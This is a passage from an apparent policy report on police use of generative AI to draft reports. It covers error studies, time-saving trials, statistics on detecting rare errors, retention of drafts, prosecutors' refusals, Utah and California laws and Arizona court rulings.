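The team first produced police reports with three kinds of generative AI and found material errors, meaning mistakes that could change a decision about charging, guilt or liability. In one assault case, the team told the AI that the victim had not gone to a medical facility but gave no reason, and the AI wrote that the victim had refused to go. A defence lawyer could use that invented refusal to suggest that the injuries were minor. Error rates differed between products and types of report, so one department's good results may not be repeated in another.

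In a second set of experiments, the researchers gave experienced officers prewritten reports that contained invented details, omissions and events in the wrong order, and asked them to make corrections. The officers missed many of the problems, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife when the police encountered him.

The memo gives no miss rate, and it notes that this was a university exercise with officers who had no training in editing AI text. They were also working on reports somebody else had prepared, whereas an officer who had faced the suspect would probably remember whether he had a knife.

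Reading an inaccurate report can change what people remember. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 participants read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated report of it. Some participants' reports contained false information. Those participants remembered the incident less accurately, and the false details also affected how they perceived it.

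The researchers tried two safeguards, asking participants to actively look for errors and showing them body-camera footage. Both largely worked. The participants had only read about the incident, so the effect on an officer who had been there could well be smaller.

Watching the footage is the better safeguard for a serious case because it also shows what the microphone missed. *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes a test of Draft One on a past case, which ABC News in Australia reported in October 2026. The draft stated that a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life. According to the officer who reviewed the footage, she had said that there were "no threats or anything like that". The error could have changed the whole case. But watching footage of an hour-long incident takes about an hour, far more time than the draft is likely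 to save.

### Hertfordshire, Anchorage and Lafayette

Police in Hertfordshire, England, tried a tool called ADA, which turns video interviews with domestic abuse victims into draft witness statements. *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025) found that it added 18.5 minutes of work per incident.

The 18.5-minute average increase combines two very different figures. Cases under investigation took 54 minutes longer with ADA, 48 of them in administrative work after the call, while non-crime calls took 14 minutes longer. Those figures produce the overall average if about 11% of the calls were investigations, which is also the share of calls that needed a statement. ADA may therefore have added closer to an hour when a statement was needed.

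However, the number of calls using ADA was too small for firm conclusions, and the calls weren't randomly assigned. Officers were testing the first version of the software, and Walley and Glasspoole-Bird call the evidence on productivity inconclusive. They add that longer calls might mean officers were taking more care. Adams lists the 18.5 minutes among the independent findings in a summary quoted by the ACLU, but that figure is much weaker evidence than the Manchester trial.

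The errors in Hertfordshire are more informative than the timings. ADA wrote that a man had "a known history of violence", which nobody had mentioned in the interview. It also added that the weather was clear and that nothing had blocked the witness's view. Many genuine statements contain such details, so invented ones are easy to overlook.

In another case, ADA wrote that a man had attempted to strangle the witness. In a statement from the same interview, the officer wrote that the man had put his hands around the witness's neck but had not squeezed. ADA also wrote that the man had taken the witness's phone and disconnected an emergency call, while the officer wrote that the man had knocked the phone out of the witness's hand. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird doubted that an officer under time pressure would check the part about the phone.

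The developers removed most of the invented details as the pilot went on, though some of their early fixes caused new errors. Officers with dyslexia or other writing difficulties were more enthusiastic about the tool and estimated that it saved them more time. Skilled writers saved less time because they spent longer correcting the drafts. If Manchester's officers varied in the same way, that would help explain why some of them liked the tool even though it saved no time on average.

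Anchorage's experience was closer to Manchester's. According to EFF, the deputy chief said the department had hoped for significant time savings but had not found them. Reviewing the drafts used up much of the time saved by generating them, and officers had to add anything they had seen but not said aloud. The department decided not to keep Draft One. Anchorage did not run a randomised trial like Manchester's, but it at least checked whether the tool saved time before committing to it.

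Lafayette, Indiana, was one of Axon's showcase customers for Draft One. Axon quotes an officer there who said the tool could produce a report in a few seconds that would otherwise take 25 to 30 minutes. The department later spent seven months testing Form One, a newer Axon product that fills in the names, addresses and other details on a report's forms. Officers in Manchester still had to enter these details themselves when they used Draft One, so a good version of Form One might save the time that Draft One did not.

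Many Lafayette officers found that Axon's Form One wasted time, according to emails that Forbes obtained and Techdirt quoted in *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026). The tool got names and licence plates wrong even when people said them clearly on camera. One officer complained that a form he used to fill in within 30 seconds now took three minutes. Axon replied that Lafayette had "early access" to the tool, implying that the finished product would be better.

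That is a reasonable reply, and officers with complaints are more likely to send emails than those without. Techdirt argues that if Form One can't copy a name correctly, there is little reason to trust Draft One with a whole incident. But the tasks differ, because a narrative with a few clumsy phrases is still usable, while a plate number with one wrong character is not. The comparison does show that a department can't assume Axon's next AI product will work just because officers liked the last one.

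### Newer models and benefits other than speed

The evidence on whether AI drafting saves time comes mostly from one city. Adams told KQED that his result was "in one agency, about one outcome at one point in time". The National Policing Institute wrote in April 2026 that two studies with random assignment had failed to find time savings, but these appear to be a single experiment: the Manchester trial and the follow-up survey of the same officers.

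The Manchester trial is also old by AI standards. Officers used a version of Draft One built on GPT-4, within weeks of the product's launch and with little practice. The best models of late 2026 are far more capable and should make fewer mistakes in following a confusing conversation, which would leave officers with less to correct. If the trial were repeated today, the tool might well save officers time.

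Better models will not remove every limit that Manchester ran into. Drafts based on audio will still leave out gestures, and an officer will still have to read each one. As drafts improve, officers are more tempted to skip the reading, which makes the few remaining errors more likely to get through. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief in Fairfax County, says in the RTI International podcast that people watch a new tool closely and then get comfortable with it. A department that reports very large savings should check whether its officers are still reading what they sign.

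AI drafting has drawn plenty of newer praise, but not from independent trials. Fradella and White report that officers testing Draft One in Warren, Michigan, had to write as little as 10% of the narrative themselves, though this figure doesn't measure time saved. According to Techdirt, Sergeant Keel of Heber City, where the draft about the frog appeared, says that AI saves him six to eight hours a week. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), a paper by the developers of another drafting tool, describes "promising" initial feedback from a pilot with 326 police agencies. With that many agencies, the developers could have run a far larger trial than Manchester's.

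Adams wrote in 2026 that no independent evaluation supported the vendors' claims. His summary, quoted by the ACLU, does include a modest success in medicine. Rotenstein and colleagues found that software that writes up appointments saved doctors about 13 minutes per eight hours of scheduled patient time. The doctors had chosen to use it, so the figure may overstate the benefit. A similar saving for police would be worth having at a low price, but it is far less than half of report-writing time.

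These tools may have benefits besides speed. Most officers interviewed in Hertfordshire said ADA let them concentrate on the victim instead of typing notes. Adams and colleagues had suggested that supervisors might send fewer AI-drafted reports back for revision, which would save time later, but the equal approval rates in the 2026 study count against this.

Axon (2024) also tested for racial bias and detected no significant difference between races in mistakes, omissions or incriminating words. That is encouraging, but according to the Federation of American Scientists memo, software transcribes accents and African-American vernacular less reliably, so independent researchers should repeat the test.

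Drafting with AI may also make it harder for officers to testify about an incident a year later. In the RTI International podcast, Adams argues that officers remember an incident better if they wrote the report than if they only reviewed it. He thinks it is unrealistic to tell police not to use these tools. He suggests that officers start with their own notes or a spoken account, have the AI turn these into a draft, and then edit every sentence. That would probably protect their memory better than starting from a finished draft, though it would use up some of the time the tool is supposed to save.

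None of these studies measured how often signed AI-drafted reports contain material errors, or whether officers make fewer such errors on their own. The comparison matters as much as the error rate because officers also leave things out when they write without help, as *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) points out. The paper suggests that using an automated tool may even make people more alert to omissions. To answer these questions, researchers would have to compare many signed reports, both AI-drafted and officer-written, with the footage.

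## Why one small agency cannot detect rare errors

The error rates in this example are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose an agency files 1,000 AI-drafted reports a year, and one in 2,000 still has a material error after the officer has reviewed and signed it. If the errors fall at random, the chance of a year without any is

(1 − p)ⁿ = (1 − 1/2,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.61

where p is the error rate and n is the number of reports. The agency therefore has a 61% chance of a perfect year with an imperfect tool. For a 95% chance of at least one error, it needs

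n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 6,000 reports

which would take six years. Five hundred such agencies would together file 500,000 reports a year, with about 250 material errors.

That calculation assumes that somebody recognises every error, which is unlikely because experienced officers missed many planted errors in the Carnegie Mellon experiments. If the agency notices only one error in five, it has a 90% chance of noticing none in a year, and would need about 30 years for a 95% chance of noticing one. Of the 500 agencies, about 450 would notice nothing that year and about 45 would notice a single error, which each chief could reasonably blame on a careless officer.

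Checking reports against the video would help, but finding no errors would not show that the tool makes none. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains a rule of thumb that drug safety researchers use for side effects that never appeared in a trial. If none of n patients had the side effect, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. By the same rule, an agency that checked all 1,000 of its reports and found no errors could rule out only error rates above about 3 in 1,000, which is six times the rate in the example.

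Small audits can still catch common faults. Besides Boulder's monthly checks, the Federation of American Scientists memo mentions that Oklahoma City tried comparing AI-drafted reports with ones officers had written. A department that checks 20 reports a month would almost certainly find a fault that affects one report in 50 eventually.

### Did the update make it worse?

When a vendor changes the model behind a tool, a department also needs to know whether the new version is worse than the old one. Suppose an update doubles the error rate from 0.5% to 1%. Even the lower rate is ten times the one in the first example, which makes the change easier to detect. The standard formula for the number of reports to check from each version is

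n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

- **p₁** and **p₂** are the old and new error rates, 0.005 and 0.01.
- **p̄** is their average, 0.0075.
- **1.96** sets the significance level at 5%, meaning a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed.
- **0.84** sets the power at 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling.

The agency would need to check about 4,700 reports from each version. At half an hour per report, checking both sets would take one person more than two years of full-time work. At the first example's error rate, detecting a doubling would take about 47,000 reports per version.

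An agency that checked 1,000 reports from each version would find, on average, five errors before the update and ten after it. It would have only about a one-in-four chance of finding a statistically significant difference. About one time in eight, the updated version would show no more errors than the old one.

A testing laboratory could manage with fewer reports by running both versions on the same recordings, including some chosen for their difficulty. A police department usually can't do this, because the old version is gone once the vendor switches.

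### A $300,000 test

Suppose a proper independent test costs $300,000, and its results are worth $1,000 to each agency that uses them, because the agency can avoid a bad product or use a good one more carefully. No single agency would pay for the test. But if 18,000 agencies used the results, they would gain $18 million in total, sixty times the cost. The test would pay for itself if 300 agencies used them.

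Economists call the results of such a test a public good. One agency can use them without leaving less for the others, and it is hard to stop agencies that didn't pay from using them too. Three hundred chiefs could contribute $1,000 each, but each would do better by letting the others pay. A company could run the test and sell the results, but its customers would be public bodies, so anyone might be able to get the results from them through a public records request.

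Bigger departments would gain more from the test. A benefit of $1,000 to a department of 20 officers is $50 an officer. At that rate, a department would need 6,000 officers to justify paying for the whole test itself, and only a handful of American departments are that big. A vendor could easily afford the test but would have little reason to publish a bad result.

### Same model, same mistakes

Agencies that use the same model are exposed to the same mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a fault in a widely used model can spread to every application built on it.

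Suppose that 100 of the 250 errors in the first example happen because the software mistakes television dialogue for people talking in the room. Each agency would get one of these errors about every five years and would probably assume it was bad luck, but someone who read all 250 could spot the pattern in an afternoon.

Buying from different vendors may not help, because two products can run on the same model. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) makes this point about insurers, and adds that a developer's fix for a fault benefits everyone who adopts the new version.

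Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend, which suggests that better models will make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them.

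Random picking is a weak baseline, however, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) allowed for this in a study of 38 models and found overlap that was above chance but modest by this measure. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, pairs of models that wrote most alike averaged 0.17 and pairs that wrote least alike averaged 0.09.

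Other studies give much higher figures. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 means they rose and fell together exactly. This probably overstates how alike the models are. Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't), so two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

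*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) is more useful for a department choosing between products, because it compares running one model twice with running two different models. On three of its four sets of estimation questions, the correlation between errors was about 0.9 for the same model and 0.6 for different models. The choice of models can matter a lot. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, while a group of other leading models averaged 0.90.

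None of these studies used police recordings, so nobody knows how often Draft One and a rival product would make the same mistake. But a department should be wary of using a second model to check the first. When Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers, the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, partly because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

Five hundred agencies sharing one model would make no more errors on average than five hundred agencies using different models of equal accuracy. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues more broadly that critics have exaggerated the harm of many organisations using one algorithm. Its main example is hiring, where the number of jobs limits how many people can be turned away. Nothing similar limits the number of false police reports, so that argument doesn't apply to policing.

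Hedden and Raghavan also suggest that using a single algorithm can make problems easier to detect and remove. That seems right for police reports, provided someone collects the errors in one place.

### How aviation and medicine collect incidents

In late 1974, the crew of a United Airlines flight misunderstood air traffic control and narrowly missed a mountain near Washington. They told their company, but the industry had no system for warning other airlines. Six weeks later, TWA Flight 514 hit the same mountain after its crew misunderstood air traffic control in the same way, killing all 92 people on board (Hooey, 2021, *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*).

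NASA has run a national reporting system for aviation safety since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and pilots, pays for it but does not learn who sent a report. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days, the FAA generally waives any fine or licence suspension. It makes exceptions for crimes, accidents and pilots with a violation in the previous five years.

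Two analysts read each report sent to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), and when they find a hazard, NASA warns whoever can fix it. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* counts 106,087 reports in 2023 and 7,436 safety alerts since 1976. After one alert, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could miss in bad weather.

*Beyond Training* (2026) cites aviation, which separates airlines, regulators and investigators, and argues that without this separation companies tend to suppress incident reports or regulators politicise them.

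The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires medical device manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions within 30 days of learning of them, according to its *Summary of MDR Reporting Requirements*. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. An equivalent rule for policing would require reports from both Axon and the police department.

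Incidents can go unreported even when the law requires reporting. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* (2026) pooled surveys of health workers and found that about 45% had come across a harmful incident involving a device, but only about 17% had ever reported one. Software problems seem especially easy to miss. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found that of 5.1 million reports to the FDA between 2015 and 2019, 215 were filed under product codes for software.

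Reports like these can show that forty hospitals have had the same problem, but they can't give an error rate either, because nobody knows how many incidents went unreported.

Police AI has no comparable system. Volunteers and researchers built the AI Incident Database, whose entry on Heber City's software comes from a local newspaper. The incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) lists Draft One as a possible hazard, based on press coverage (*Concerns Over AI-Generated Police Reports*, 2024). An error that no journalist hears about will probably not appear in either. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) adds that AI incident databases have no equivalent of aviation's investigators.

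Policing has tried to copy aviation's system to collect a different kind of incident, in which an officer was nearly killed or seriously injured. The National Policing Institute's *Law Enforcement Officer Near Miss Reporting System* has received "nearly 200" reports since 2014. NASA gets about twice that many every working day. The COPS Office's *One on One with … LEO Near Miss* noted at the launch that reviewing colleagues' mistakes without punishing them had never been common in policing. If officers rarely report their own narrow escapes, they may be even less willing to report that they signed a false statement.

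Police could not copy aviation's confidentiality in full. NASA removes the names and destroys the original reports, but a defendant may have a right to know about an error in a police report. In a workable system, the department would probably first correct the case and tell the prosecutor, then send an account of the error, without names, to a national collection.

### Big departments and vendors

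Large agencies do have enough cases. At its early pace, Palm Beach would produce roughly 9,000 AI-drafted reports a year. If one report in 2,000 contained an error, the agency would almost certainly have at least one such report a year, and it could collect 4,700 reports from each version of the software in about six months.

Someone would still have to check for errors. Without an audit, if Palm Beach had a one-in-five chance of noticing each error, it would have about a 40% chance of noticing none all year. Even if it ran an audit, its findings might not apply to a rural department, and it would have no duty to share them. The biggest customers should run audits anyway, since theirs would be the most informative.

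A vendor is better placed in some ways, because it serves all the agencies and can send them all a fix. But Axon can't tell whether a report is accurate, such as whether the suspect had a knife, just from knowing that an officer used Draft One. Officers' corrections would give useful clues, but no one can trace them once the original draft is gone. Axon also told the newspaper Westword that it develops products without customer data "whenever possible", though agencies can volunteer to share some. This is good for privacy but makes errors harder to find.

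Even a company with far more data can miss a decline in quality. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made its programming tool worse in March and April 2026. The company's own tests and internal use did not at first reproduce the problems, and it struggled to distinguish users' complaints from the usual variation in feedback. One bug got past human and automated reviews and took more than a week to track down. Anthropic said that users who sent in specific examples made the fixes possible. Willison's *A postmortem of three recent issues* quotes the company's account of earlier bugs, when privacy controls kept engineers from seeing the conversations they needed to examine.

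Programmers complain quickly when their code stops working. But a person misquoted in a police report may not see the report for months, if ever, and would have no reason to contact Axon.

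## Missing drafts, prosecutors' refusals and the first state laws

When an officer corrects an AI-written draft, the correction is evidence of what the software got wrong. In July 2025 EFF published an investigation showing that Draft One did not keep this evidence. EFF had collected police reports, emails, contracts and software settings from agencies that used the product.

Corrections matter because they are much more common than the errors officers miss. If officers catch nine errors in ten, the earlier invented rate of one material error in 2,000 signed reports means that one draft in 200 had an error. An agency filing 1,000 reports a year would have about five faulty drafts, and officers would fix four or five of them. A reviewer could find those corrections by comparing the drafts with the signed reports, without watching any video. Officers would miss an error only about once every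 two years, and finding it would require the footage.

### "Disclosure headaches"

At a roundtable about Draft One, someone asked Axon's senior product manager for generative AI whether people could later see which parts of a report the AI had suggested. He replied that Axon did not store the original draft, "and that's by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Axon kept the edited version only if the officer submitted it to Axon's own records system.

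American prosecutors must disclose to defendants evidence that helps their case, including evidence that undermines a police witness. A draft could qualify if, for example, it showed that the officer had deleted something a witness said. If the draft no longer exists, nobody has to find it, read it or hand it over, but the defendant may lose evidence they had a right to see.

Axon's logs recorded when an officer requested a draft and when the officer signed the acknowledgement, but not the draft's text. A department also could not export a list of all its Draft One reports. An auditor might have to go through hundreds of officers' logs one at a time unless the department required a searchable disclosure, as Palm Beach County did and Lafayette did not.

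Axon's internal tracking was better than anything it gave its customers. The police in Frederick, Colorado, found this out in August 2024, when a Politico reporter asked for their AI-drafted reports. Axon first warned the department that pulling the records was "not going to be graceful". It then exported the data itself, and only afterwards sent the department code for doing so.

### Is it like a word processor?

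Another Axon employee, its director of strategic relationships for justice customers, defended the design at the same roundtable, arguing that officers who type reports in a word processor do not have to save every version, so there is no reason to save the AI's. EFF answered that a word processor holds one person's thinking, while Draft One adds text from a second party.

Axon's comparison is partly fair. A court would learn very little from a half-finished sentence in an officer's own draft, and police could reasonably object to a rule that preserved every keystroke. But an officer who typed the whole report can explain where each sentence came from, whereas with Draft One some sentences came from a model that nobody can cross-examine. A model's discarded draft is also evidence about a product that many other agencies use, while an officer's concerns only one report.

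A closer comparison would be a colleague who was not at the scene but listened to the recording and wrote the report for the officer to sign. A defence lawyer would want to see the colleague's draft.

Storage cost doesn't justify failing to keep the drafts either. A thousand drafts of 500 words each take up about three megabytes, roughly as much as a few seconds of body-camera video, and Axon already stores hours of that video.

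The best reason for deleting drafts is fairness to officers. A lawyer could quote a false sentence from a draft as the officer's own, even though the officer had caught and removed it. A law can address this problem while still preserving the draft, as California's law later did.

### What a signed report cannot show

Suppose a signed report states that a suspect clenched his fists. The officer may have seen this and typed it in, or may have said it aloud on camera and the model wrote it down. The model may also have made it up.

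If the recording contains no mention of fists, a court still cannot tell whether the officer remembered them or the model invented them. The video might help if the camera was pointing the right way. The first draft would show whether the model wrote the sentence. Running the recording through the software again would not reliably reproduce that draft, because the model may write something different the second time and Axon may have replaced it since. EFF adds that when an officer generated several drafts of one report, nobody could check whether the AI had interpreted the audio differently each time.

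Copying and pasting can also hide an officer's use of AI, because readers cannot tell where the pasted text came from unless the report includes a disclosure. Criminal Legal News' *Generative Suspicion*, drawing on Ferguson's research, says that some departments cannot identify their AI-drafted reports for this reason. In Campbell, California, police began using Draft One before Axon had finished a disclosure feature, although the county's district attorney had already suggested that each report include a disclosure. The records supervisor told staff that they might notice "a significant difference" in the narratives and asked them to pass on any comments from prosecutors.

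Researchers, like courts, cannot tell whether a biased phrase came from the officer or the model, or whether officers generally edit the drafts or just sign them. The ACLU (2024), again citing Ferguson, points out that data compiled from police reports can affect property values and city budgets. A consistent slant in the model could therefore matter even in cases that never reach court.

Axon also has a conflict of interest that most software companies do not, because it makes Tasers. A lawsuit over a Taser injury may depend partly on how the police report describes the shock, and Axon writes the instructions for the software that drafts that description. Whether the report says that the Taser "was effective" or that the man "fell and hit his head" could affect Axon's liability and the Taser's reputation. This does not mean that Axon has slanted the drafts. Comparing saved drafts of Taser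 incidents with the footage would be the obvious way to check, and it would help Axon if the drafts were fair.

### King County refuses AI-drafted reports

In September 2024 prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told local police in a memo that they would not accept any report narrative written with the help of AI. They were the first prosecutors in the country to announce such a refusal publicly, according to Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025). GeekWire obtained the memo, written by chief deputy prosecutor Daniel Clark, and published it in full.

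Clark ruled out public chatbots mainly because they could expose confidential police information. Draft One met the confidentiality rules, but he objected that it did not save its drafts, track its error rate or count the errors that officers had fixed. His office had seen, for example, "an otherwise excellent report" that mentioned an officer who was not at the scene.

A tired officer could easily miss that. Clark worried that the officer would then testify that the report was accurate, the defence would prove that it was not, and the officer would blame the AI but have no draft to prove it. Prosecutors may have to tell the defence about this in the officer's later cases too, since it bears on whether the officer can be believed, and that can end a police officer's career.

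Axon had discarded the drafts partly to spare prosecutors trouble, but the missing drafts were one reason King County prosecutors rejected the product. Axon replied that it had calibrated the model to minimise speculation and that an officer had to review and approve every report, but it did not address the missing drafts.

Prosecutors have power over police reports because they decide which cases to bring. Clark's memo applied to every police agency that sent cases to his office, however the agency had acquired its software, and it required no vote by a council or legislature. But it is hard to enforce because the office has to rely on officers to admit what they used. Experienced supervisors could not pick out AI-drafted reports in the blind test by Adams and his team, and there is little reason to think prosecutors would do better.

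The refusal also covered only criminal cases. In an April 2025 letter, Seattle's Office of Police Accountability considered an allegation that a police employee had used AI to draft emails and reports of a type associated with the use of force. The office concluded that the prosecutors' policy did not apply because this was not a criminal case, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Seattle Office of Police Accountability recommends SPD develop policy around AI use*. The police department's computer policy gave employees no guidance on AI. The city had a policy asking staff to disclose AI use, but the police manual did not mention it. It seems strange to leave AI unregulated in use-of-force reports, where officers have the most reason to choose their words carefully.

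Other prosecutors have reached different conclusions. Prosecutors in Boulder were impressed with Draft One, while those in Oklahoma City advised caution. Kym Worthy, the prosecutor of Wayne County, Michigan, which includes Detroit, warned police chiefs in 2026 that AI errors can jeopardise court cases. She was also working on a countywide policy, according to the Daily Press. By then, a "small but growing number" of Michigan departments had turned to AI for reports (Jones, 2026, *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*).

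Worthy's warning came two years after King County's memo. Clark had mentioned a national committee of prosecutors working on AI, but the United States has more than 2,000 local prosecutors' offices, and each can make its own decision. Leaving the matter to prosecutors therefore reduces the number of separate decisions, but policies could still differ from office to office.

### The laws of Utah and California

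At least two states have passed laws specifically about AI-drafted police reports. Utah's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) took effect on 7 May 2025. California's governor signed SB 524, now section 13663 of the California Penal Code, that October. Utah's disclosure requirement was already in force by then, although Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* calls California the first state to require disclosure.

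| Subject | Utah | California |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A disclaimer that the record contains AI-generated content | A fixed sentence, plus the name of every AI program used |
| Certification | The author has read the report and reviewed it for accuracy | The officer has reviewed the report and its facts are true and correct |
| First draft | No requirement | The agency keeps it for as long as the final report |
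| Audit trail | No requirement | Must show who used the AI and which footage it used |
| Vendors | No limits | No sharing, selling or other use of police data, with exceptions |
| Agency policy | Must list the permitted AI tools and tasks | Must require the disclosure and the signature |

**Disclosure.** California requires the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence" to appear prominently on each page or in the body of the text. The fixed wording makes these reports easy to find, so an agency that follows the law should not have Lafayette's problem. Neither law requires the report to explain which parts the AI wrote.

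The certification clause probably changes the least, since Draft One already asked officers to sign a similar statement. A signature makes it clear who is responsible for an error but does not help the officer notice it.

California's clause on retaining drafts addresses EFF's main complaint, because it lets a court compare the first draft with the signed report. It also specifies that a draft is not an officer's statement, which protects officers who correct the AI's mistakes. An earlier version, published by the California Legislature (2025), would have preserved every draft, but the final law mentions only the first. If an officer rejects one draft, generates another and edits that, the agency may have kept only the rejected draft. Anyone comparing it with the signed report could then mistake the model's changes for the officer's.

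The earlier version would also have required the drafting program to keep the audit trail, but the final law gives that job to the police agency. The agency must log who used the AI and which recordings the report was based on, but not which version of the model wrote it. If errors rise after an update, the records may not show why.

In California, a vendor may use an agency's information only for the agency's purposes or under a court order, except that it may also access the data to fix faults, reduce bias, improve accuracy or refine the system. This exception is sensible because it lets Axon study officers' corrections across many departments, but "system refinement" is vague, and a vendor might argue that it covers training its next product. The law does not require vendors to tell anyone about the faults they find.

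The two laws also cover different tools. Utah's applies to any generative AI used to write a police report or other police record. California's definition starts broadly, then refers to systems that work from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. It might not cover an officer who types a few notes into a public chatbot, though a court could treat the named systems as examples. That gap would be unfortunate because a chatbot given so little information may add many details the officer did not supply.

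The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department has copied California's requirements into its manual, as its *Law Enforcement use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* shows. But the statute sets no penalty for agencies that ignore it and assigns no state body to inspect the drafts. It covers one of the five jobs of oversight, keeping records, and makes it easier to list who uses the tools. It does not require independent testing or a shared collection of errors. Thousands of retained drafts could sit in separate police systems without anyone comparing them with the final reports.

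Utah's law has an even bigger gap, since it doesn't require agencies to keep drafts. In 2026 its sponsor, Senator Stephanie Pitcher, proposed a different improvement. As introduced, *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have made each police agency publish a list of its AI tools and their safeguard settings. For a report-writing tool, these might include a minimum amount of editing, planted errors and limits on the types of crime. The agency would also have had to disclose whether it required each setting, left it unused or let officers turn it off.

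A police chief could then have seen how every other department in Utah had set up the same product, with very little burden on anyone. A later version from the Utah Legislature (2026) focused instead on publishing each agency's generative AI policy. According to FastDemocracy's record of the *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), the bill passed the Senate 28–0, but the House killed it on 6 March.

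### Can Draft One comply?

EFF argued in July 2025 that Draft One could not comply with SB 524, because Axon had designed it to discard the draft that the bill would require agencies to keep. That was true at the time, but the problem is easy to fix. Axon could save the text automatically, or a department could tell officers to copy each draft into a file before editing it. The second method is much less reliable, since an officer in a hurry could forget.

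It is unclear which method California's agencies now use, or whether Axon offers to store first drafts for customers in other states. If Axon has built this feature for California, offering it elsewhere should cost very little. Departments outside California can ask for it when they renew their contracts, and prosecutors could make it a condition of accepting AI-drafted reports. Requiring stored drafts seems a better policy than King County's ban, at least once somebody has tested the drafts for accuracy, because it would produce evidence of how well the software works.

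### An Arizona court asks what the AI wrote

On 29 October 2026 an Arizona state trooper arrested Anthony Quidera on suspicion of drink-driving. The trooper reported that Quidera was driving at about 100 miles an hour, smelled of alcohol and had open containers in the car. Quidera showed all six signs of intoxication that the trooper looked for in roadside tests. The trooper's statement ended with a disclosure that Truleo's AI had helped generate it and that all the facts came from the officer's account.

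Commissioner Daniel Fenzel of the Maricopa County Superior Court said he was "unable to meaningfully weigh" whether an AI had written the allegations. He therefore could not determine whether there were reasonable grounds to believe Quidera had committed a crime (probable cause), and released him. The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Judge Tosses DUI Case After Trooper's AI-Written Report* (2026) called this a dismissal, but ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026) shows that the case could still go ahead. Henderson's *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* (2026) reports that Quidera then missed his November court date.

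Sean Harrington, who directs a legal technology lab at Arizona State University, told The Phoenix Focal that the decision "didn't really seem to hold water". He said no rule stopped officers from using AI to draft such statements, and that they remained responsible for the facts. He has a good point, because the trooper had vouched for specific observations that would mean the same thing in different words. The state police also require troopers to check every draft against the body-camera footage and correct any errors. But Fenzel could not tell from the report whether the trooper had done this, and the first draft would at least have shown him what the AI wrote and what the trooper changed.

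The ruling also gives officers an incentive not to mention their use of AI where disclosure is voluntary. If the trooper had used AI without saying so, Fenzel would have had no such reason to doubt the report.

Fenzel took a more moderate approach in a second case, described in The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026). Police in Gilbert had used Draft One to report a domestic dispute in which a woman allegedly held a knife in front of a relative's face. He found no probable cause for the felony assault charge, mainly because the report described no specific threats and no movement towards the alleged victim. He accepted the lesser charges but gave the evidence limited weight because he had so little information about what the AI had contributed, a problem that any changes Axon may have made for California had not solved in Arizona.

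On 10 November, after the Quidera ruling, the county's prosecutors emailed police a suggested disclosure, but admitted that they did not yet know exactly what judges wanted (Grigg, 2026, *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*). Under the suggested wording, officers would declare that they had used AI "solely as an administrative writing aid", for tasks such as grammar and formatting, and that all the facts came from their own investigation.

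This may be accurate for an officer who uses AI to tidy up finished notes, but it would be misleading for Draft One, which writes the first version of the narrative from the recording before the officer has typed anything. An officer who copied the sentence into a Draft One report could be signing a false statement about the AI, even if everything in the report about the suspect was true.

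## City halls, schools and social services since 2023

City governments, school districts and social service agencies buy language models under much the same rules as police departments, often with no more expertise. Four cases since 2023 are documented well enough to compare with policing. Journalists uncovered much of what went wrong, and they look for failures, so these cases are poor evidence of how often such projects fail.

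### New York's business chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot as a pilot in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. The city promised them "actionable and trusted information", according to Allen's *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws*. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's cloud platform, and StateScoop reported that building its foundations cost nearly $600,000.

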